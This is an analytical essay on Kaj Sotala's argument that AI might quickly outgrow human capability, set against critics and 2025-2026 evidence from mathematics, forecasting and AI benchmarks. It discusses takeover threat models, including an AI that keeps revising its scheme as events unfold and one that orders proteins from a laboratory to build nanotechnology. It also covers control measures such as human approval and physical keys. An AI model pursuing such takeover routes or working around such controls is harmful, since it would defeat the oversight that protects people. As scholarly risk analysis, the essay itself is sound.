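- Nerve signals travel slowly.
- Larger brains devote more of their volume to wiring.
- The channels that carry electrical signals in neurons are somewhat unreliable.

These limits have no obvious connection to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits began to fall sharply at exactly the level human biology allows.

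This is a good argument against assuming that humans are at the limit, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is. Sotala accepts that returns might have been diminishing all along but still large enough for evolution to favour more intelligence. Tomasik quotes an observation by Hanson that suggests diminishing returns. Computers and better communication made engineers much more capable for decades, but hardware did not improve any faster, because the design problems got harder too.

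### Does learning have to wait for the world?

In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2016) thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely. He expects the first human-level AI to need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and to use them fairly efficiently, which leaves little room for an explosive increase in either resources or efficiency. Intelligence also depends on knowledge, and a system has to interact with the world to gain more. Hibbard adds that larger mammal brains need more connections per neuron, so a brain-like AI may be hard to scale up. Sotala counts the growing share of wiring in larger brains as a biological limit that an AI might avoid. Communication also uses resources in computers, so evidence from brains can't settle whether an AI would be hard to scale up.

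On the role of knowledge, Hibbard relies on Matt Mahoney, who had tried to define recursive self-improvement mathematically. Yampolskiy summarises Mahoney's result in *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*. Mahoney considers a series of programs, each of which writes a successor that is better at achieving some goal. He proves that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program (the length of its shortest description) grows no faster than the logarithm of n.

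Anyone who has the first program can produce the nth by running the self-improvement process n times, so a complete description of the nth program needs only the first program, the number n and a short instruction. Writing down n takes about log₂(n) bits, so even a million rounds of self-improvement add only about 20 bits. In this sense, a program that works in isolation gains almost no information.

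The proof has little bearing on practical ability, however, because a short program can be extremely capable. A program that plays perfect Go by checking every possible game would be short, but it would never finish a move. A program that played well in a reasonable time would be a huge improvement, even if its description were hardly any longer. Yudkowsky similarly objects that Mahoney's result would rule out an intelligence explosion only if an isolated machine had to increase its complexity to do anything powerful, which he calls "blatantly false". In a 2008 mailing-list message, *A model of RSI*, Mahoney described the self-improving program he had written as "rather trivial". A definition that a trivial program meets does not capture what people fear or hope for from self-improving AI. Still, a system cannot learn facts by thought alone if it has not observed them and cannot infer them.

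Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, develops that last point. He considers an agent that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which combines what the agent thought beforehand, its prior, with how well each hypothesis fits the data. Such an agent could improve its predictions in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, until its calculations were perfect.
- It could calculate faster, until it reached the limits of its hardware.
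- It could start with a better prior, but without data it has no intelligent way to choose one.
- It could get better data, which has no fixed limit but requires contact with the world.

Rewriting its own code would therefore not be enough, and the speed of improvement would depend on how hard it was to get data and hardware. Benthall also changes Bostrom's model, in which the rate of improvement is optimization power divided by recalcitrance. If both grow in proportion to intelligence, the rate becomes

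dI/dt = (aI + b) / (cI + d)

Here I is intelligence and a, b, c and d are positive constants. As I becomes large, the rate approaches a/c, so intelligence grows steadily instead of exponentially.

Benthall says this argument is not decisive. Recalcitrance might not rise in this way, and steady growth could still be fast if a/c were large. His argument about limits on calculation has the same weakness as Lawrence's about limits on prediction, since neither shows how close any system is to those limits. Exact Bayesian calculation is far too slow for most realistic problems, so better approximations might help an agent a great deal before it reached the limits.

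Sotala mentions Benthall only in passing, but his reply to Hibbard applies to both. A learner does need feedback, but it can come from records. Chess students spend more time studying published games than playing opponents. They predict the grandmaster's next move, look it up and work out what they missed. AlphaGo likewise learned from human games and by playing against itself. An AI could also study a vast number of games in parallel.

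Sotala recognises that games with fixed rules are a special case. A simulation of human behaviour can be no better than the AI's existing model of people, so the AI needs outside data to find the model's errors. He suggests that it could download videos, forums, email lists, social media and psychology research without waiting for people to respond. He also thinks an AI could master mathematics and software security largely without outside interaction. Physics would probably need new experiments, but an AI might become capable enough by concentrating on the easier fields. He concludes that its learning would not necessarily be "strongly interaction-constrained".

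The reply works best for mathematics, where a system can check a proof without observing the world. It works less well for human behaviour, because records show the results of choices people have made, but not what would happen if an AI did something new. An AI may have to try unfamiliar actions and wait to learn which ones work. Benthall also notes that a biased sample can make predictions worse, even for an agent that reasons perfectly.

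Records may also speed up AI progress less than Sotala suggests. Tomasik shares the objection that earlier systems would already have read much of the internet, and adds that humanity as a whole has read most of it too, since people wrote it. Records would produce a sudden leap only if a new system learned much more than its predecessors did from the same material. That is possible if Sotala is right about learning from less data, but the speed would then come from a better way of learning, not from the records.

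### How the conclusion changed

Sotala's closing summaries differ much more than the arguments leading up to them:

| Subject | 2016 draft | 2017 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of prediction | Not much of a meaningful upper bound on AI's capabilities | No such statement |
| Performance | AI could outperform humans in crucial domains | A reasonable chance that AI could substantially outperform humans in many domains |
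| Minimum time | No practical lower bound found, apart from trivial physical limits | No such statement |
| Speed | Takeover within days or weeks remains plausible | Depends on progress in algorithms and hardware, but could be very fast |

The version still online differs from what Sotala wrote in September 2016, since it cites Benthall's February 2017 paper and web pages retrieved that March. Sotala does not explain in either version why the conclusion changed.

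Sotala also removed a comparison with AlphaGo. In the draft, he estimated that its versions had trained for perhaps a year in total, while Lee Sedol had been playing professionally since 1995. He wrote that a twenty-fold advantage in learning speed could matter a great deal, especially in situations new to people. The comparison holds for calendar time, but AlphaGo needed far more games than any person could play. It was much less efficient than Lee in its use of data, which is the measure Sotala uses in his own definition of capability.

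The draft's statement that it found no lower bound was weaker than it may sound. It reflected how little anyone knew, and was compatible with a takeover in days or in decades. The published paper is more useful because it names a condition. Progress could be very fast if an AI that had reached roughly human level needed only larger simulations and more streams of attention, and no genuinely new ideas.

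Sotala does not estimate how likely that is, and some of his own evidence counts against it. He had argued that extra computer memory would not by itself enlarge a mind's working memory, and that chimpanzees could not have become human through larger brains alone. If the step beyond human level is similar, it will need new ideas, and the research on expertise does not show how long those take to find. AI systems are built differently from brains, though, so scaling might do more for them than it did for our ancestors.

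The published paper is more cautious than the draft in some places but not all. In the draft, Sotala wrote that software advances "might be doable" through mostly theoretical research, while in the paper he wrote that algorithmic advances "seem doable". He also kept the statement in his introduction that nobody can rule out AI gaining significant real-world capabilities in a relatively brief time. The paper therefore still allows for the fast takeoff that Bostrom and Yudkowsky described, but no longer gives a timescale of days or weeks.

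In both versions, Sotala argues that an AI would not need a complete master plan, and he illustrates this with two terms from TV Tropes, a website about storytelling conventions. A schemer in a "Xanatos Gambit" has prepared for every outcome, while one playing "Xanatos Speed Chess" keeps revising the plan as events unfold. Sotala thinks a superintelligent AI might behave more like the second schemer, in which case its advantage would come from adapting faster than its human opponents.

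### Other AI systems

The size of that advantage would depend on who the opponents are and what tools they have. Sotala calls this an important question but acknowledges that he has not dealt with it properly, and leaves it outside the paper's scope. By the time anyone can build a general AI, there will also be sophisticated narrow AI systems, and people could use some of them to detect a general AI and respond to it. Other narrow systems might already be profiling people to manipulate them, so a general AI with the same skill would gain less from it.

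He takes the point from Tomasik, who compares imagining human-level AI in today's world to imagining a *Tyrannosaurus rex* in a modern city. Tomasik expects narrow systems to surpass people in one field after another before any AI does so in all of them. A system trained on war games, for example, could help plan a military response to a rogue AI. He also cites the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, when automatic trading drove prices down faster than people could follow and an automatic circuit breaker stopped the fall. Hibbard similarly expects AI to be good at finding AI systems run in secret.

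The circuit breaker is an encouraging example, but its designers knew what sort of failure to prepare for, and a market does not try to get around its safeguards. Tomasik also concedes that digital minds could think much faster than people and copy themselves, and he considers these perhaps the strongest arguments for a rapid takeoff. Other developers would have fast systems too, so one project would keep a decisive lead only if it were far enough ahead. The research on human expertise cannot settle whether any project would be, because it compares a possible AI with people working unaided.

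## 2018 to 2026: reception and later evidence

A year after the paper, Sotala returned to the question of how large a lead an AI would need to be dangerous. His book chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world, from a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to do catastrophic damage. An AI might have the second even if it could not defeat every rival. The chapter describes many ways an AI could gain such an advantage, and some are slow, such as people gradually handing more decisions to AI systems, so a fast takeoff is only one of the dangers Sotala considers.

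Hendrik Luuk, who published a formal argument against fast takeoff in November 2026, cites this chapter but not the 2017 paper. Other critics argue against Bostrom or the philosopher David Chalmers. They address the same question as Sotala without responding to him, but his paper contains replies to most of their arguments.

### Growth, bottlenecks and experiments

Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against a stronger claim than Sotala's, namely that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Growth of 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to produce a thousandfold increase, and doubling every two years would take 20 years. In Bostrom's model, intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, increases a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite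 at 18 months. Thorstad thinks such a claim needs extraordinary evidence, not just evidence that leaves the possibility open.

Sotala claims only that nobody can rule out a rapid rise, so the two positions are compatible. But that claim establishes little by Thorstad's standard, since someone who can't rule out a rapid rise can still think it very unlikely.

Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up its pace only by spending far more. Thorstad concedes that this difficulty may not prevent research from going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. Sotala may not need AI to go further than that, because he argues that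 fairly limited improvements could add a lot of capability.

Bottlenecks are another obstacle. If nine-tenths of a computation can speed up without limit but the last tenth cannot speed up at all, the whole becomes at most ten times faster. This limit holds for a fixed method, but a new algorithm might avoid the slow step.

*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2018, raises a problem for the idea that an AI could learn quickly from records. Fast reading helps an existing system, but the time that matters is how long it takes to build the next, more capable one. Sotala's examples of chess students and AlphaGo do not address this, so his answer has to come from his separate argument that developing better algorithms takes mostly theoretical work. The post questions that argument too, on the grounds that the many parts of an advanced AI will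 probably need a great deal of trial and error before they work well together.

The post's author also argues that an AI could not gain a decisive advantage without new technology, which requires prototypes, factories and experiments on physical systems. A commenter replied with Yudkowsky's scenario in which an AI emails a DNA sequence to a laboratory, receives the protein by mail and uses it to start building nanotechnology. The author answered that a few days' deliveries would contain very little protein, and that building and equipping a laboratory takes time. Sotala thinks an AI might get enough capability from fields that need no new experiments.

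Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the point about experiments into a mathematical model. An agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the most useful one available, and otherwise it picks at random, in which case the hypothesis is useful with probability r. Its chance of choosing a useful hypothesis is therefore

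π(β) = β + (1 − β) × r

More intelligent agents have a higher β, but a test takes the same time whoever runs it. Suppose one agent has a β of 0.9, another has a β of 0.1, and one hypothesis in twenty is useful. The first agent makes a useful choice 90.5 percent of the time and the second 14.5 percent, so the first is about six times faster. As useful hypotheses become rarer, this advantage approaches but never exceeds nine, the ratio of the two values of β.

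Luuk's 3,000 simulations stayed below that ceiling. With the same two levels of intelligence, the smarter agent was 1.8 times as fast when most of the knowledge was already available and few hypotheses were useless, and 8.9 times as fast in a physical setting without safeguards. Even an agent that chose perfectly needed 902 units of time when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one. In a digital setting, requiring slow authorisation for some key steps reduced the smarter agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

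The ceiling is less informative than it looks because Luuk chose the values of β and did not measure them in people or AI systems. If the ordinary agent's β were 0.009, the ceiling would be 100. The model also leaves out the ability Sotala uses to define capability, which is learning more than others from the same result, because each test in the model settles only the hypothesis being tested.

The underlying point does not depend on the model. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012, and better reasoning alone could not have confirmed it. Luuk makes an exception for mathematics and for digital domains where tests are fast. Sotala's list of fields that an AI could learn without outside interaction is similar. They disagree mainly about how much power an AI could get from those fields. Luuk thinks that physical keys and independent human approval could prevent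 an AI from using digital skill to take control of the world.

### Forecasting

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams with simple tools. This prediction conflicts directly with Sotala's expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor think much of the remaining error is irreducible. Their view resembles Lawrence's argument about the limits of prediction, but they also say where the limit is, placing it close to the level of the best human forecasters.

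Sotala would point to the forecasting tournament, where the best forecasters were far more accurate than the rest, probably without considering vastly more factors. But Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with trained forecasters, and the tournament does not show how far anyone could surpass the best of them.

Some evidence comes from ForecastBench, a continuing comparison in which the Forecasting Research Institute scores people and language models on questions from prediction markets and on questions about data series such as share prices. Constant fifty-fifty guessing scores 0.25 on its scale, half what it scores on the scale Sotala uses. In October 2025, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions, the institute put superforecasters at 0.081 and the best language model at 0.101. The best models had been improving by about 0.016 a year, a rate that would close the gap in around fifteen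 months. The institute gave a range of December 2025 to January 2028 for when models would draw level. In tournaments run by the forecasting site Metaculus, professional forecasters still had a clear lead over AI systems in the second quarter of 2025.

These results support the modest part of Sotala's case. Language models came close to the best human forecasters within a few years, even though he found that many human experts did poorly at forecasting. But the results do not show AI substantially outperforming people, and a straight line through past scores cannot show whether progress will stop near the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction would fail only if AI clearly outperformed people on geopolitical questions, since a model could score well on share prices or temperatures by using past frequencies carefully.

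### Mathematics, software and the laboratory

Sotala's expectation that AI could master mathematics largely without outside interaction has held up very well. He cited 2016 work by Daniel Whalen as a preliminary attempt.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch. The company withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made reportable progress on a little over 9 percent. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, noted in November that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. Such checking gives an AI the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein considered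 necessary for expertise.

Another result from October bears on Sotala's idea that mathematical skill would help AI write better software. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted this assumption with a computer-checked proof. Anthropic separately reported that one of its internal models had found the core of a faster algorithm without human input. An AI can therefore discover important algorithms by reasoning alone. However, an algorithm that is faster on large enough problems may be slower on the ones people need to solve, and a better method for 3-SAT does not by itself make an AI learn faster.

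AI has also improved considerably at software security, Sotala's other example. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on one restricted Anthropic model. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Defenders benefit from the same skills. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written computer-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Sotala left out this kind of complication when he excluded the effect of other AI systems from the scope of his paper.

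The pattern changes in biology, where designs have to be tested in a laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could help design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. According to UA.News, which summarised a report in *Nature*, about 11 percent of the designs bound their targets, so a laboratory would need about nine tests for each success. It can run those tests at the same time, which weakens the comparison with Luuk's model, where each test waits for the last. But a more intelligent designer does not make any single test faster, and showing that a protein works safely in a patient takes much longer than showing that it binds.

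### Learning from little data

Sotala's definition of capability requires learning from little data as well as getting good results. Sotala suggested that AI might both absorb huge datasets and learn from "superhumanly small amounts of data". Today's language models do absorb huge datasets, but developers do not train them on such small amounts.

Alex Warstadt and colleagues invited teams to train language models on no more words than a child encounters, and reported the results in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023). Children can acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, whereas large language models typically need a thousand to ten thousand times as many. The winning design did better on the competition's tests of grammar and understanding than some models trained on trillions of words. Better methods can therefore greatly reduce the data a model needs, as Sotala expected,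 but these small models were still not as capable as people.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A child also learns from seeing, touching and talking to people, and no child learns dozens of languages, several sciences and programming from the same 100 million words. It is also unfair to count only a model's initial training as learning, because a trained language model can often pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions. Adult experts likewise learn quickly because of decades of earlier experience, so it is reasonable to compare how much an expert and a trained model each learn from new evidence.

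Jaffe and Sherburn did something close to this in *TasteVal* (October 2026). They gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments each time. They compared the model with the best attempt on each problem from 24 recruited experts. Opus 5.5 used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently, and this measure of efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

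This is the best available evidence for Sotala's claim about learning from less, because it measures how much a learner gains from resource-intensive observations. It also shows that Luuk's model omits a good researcher's ability to choose more informative experiments. The evidence covers only eight problems in a single field, which AI developers have strong reasons to train their models for. It also measures computing power, which is not quite the same as the amount of data. Still, models can now be very inefficient in their initial training but more efficient than experts at choosing what to find out next. Sotala's single definition of capability does not distinguish between these two kinds of efficiency.

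### The pace of progress and where it came from

Sotala reported that most experts at the time expected human-level AI to take several decades or more. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) describe how those expectations have changed. In the latest large survey they cite, AI researchers' median estimate for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a survey a year before. The same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Differences in wording can move such estimates by ten to fifteen years, so the shift towards earlier dates is more reliable than the dates themselves. The surveys cover when AI will reach human level, and provide little evidence about how quickly it would then improve.

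METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has made more direct measurements. A model's "time horizon" is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its tasks, mostly in software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

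At that pace, a thousandfold increase would take about three years, far less than the twenty years in Thorstad's example of doubling every two years. But a time horizon doesn't measure intelligence, and a model that can do tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as capable in general. Sarma and colleagues suggest a more practical use for such figures, proposing that planners rethink long timelines once AI can complete software projects of several weeks without help. If METR's trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of two working weeks, or 80 hours, in less than six months, though a model that succeeds half the time would still fail on many such projects.

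For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models less tidy tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent, although the two are roughly equal on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

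The models' mistakes are more informative than their scores. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. In Ericsson's account, experts judge their own performance against their mental representations, and the models did this poorly. AI has done best in mathematics and software, where a proof checker or a test gives clear feedback, and worse where someone has to judge whether research is any good. This fits the older research on expertise. However, one organisation's tasks are a small sample, and its employees know its standards better than any outsider.

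In Sotala's view, very fast progress depended on whether AI could get beyond human level mostly by scaling up, without genuinely new ideas. Progress so far has needed both scaling and new ideas. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues found that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power language models needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, but the growth in computing power contributed even more. Since then, developers have also used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering, which applies an old method to a new use and takes a great deal of computing power.

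One recent result looks much like the parallel attention that Sotala imagined. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, the equivalent of about a hundred years of work. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the result shows what scale can do with an idea that people supplied, but is weaker evidence that scale can replace new ideas.

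Sotala has doubted that scaling will be enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). In an April 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs for AGI*, he described language models failing at simple tasks such as a sliding-tile puzzle. He took this as a sign that they had not learned to reason as generally as their successes suggested. He added that later models' success on the same tasks would not be evidence against his view, because developers could fix particular failures without fixing the cause.

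That is a fair warning about publicised examples, but it makes his view hard to test. New problems that nobody could have trained for are a better test, and the mathematical results of 2026 include many. Those results make it much less plausible that language models merely repeat familiar patterns of reasoning. Epoch's findings suggest that something is still missing, but they do not show whether more computing power would supply it or a new idea is needed.
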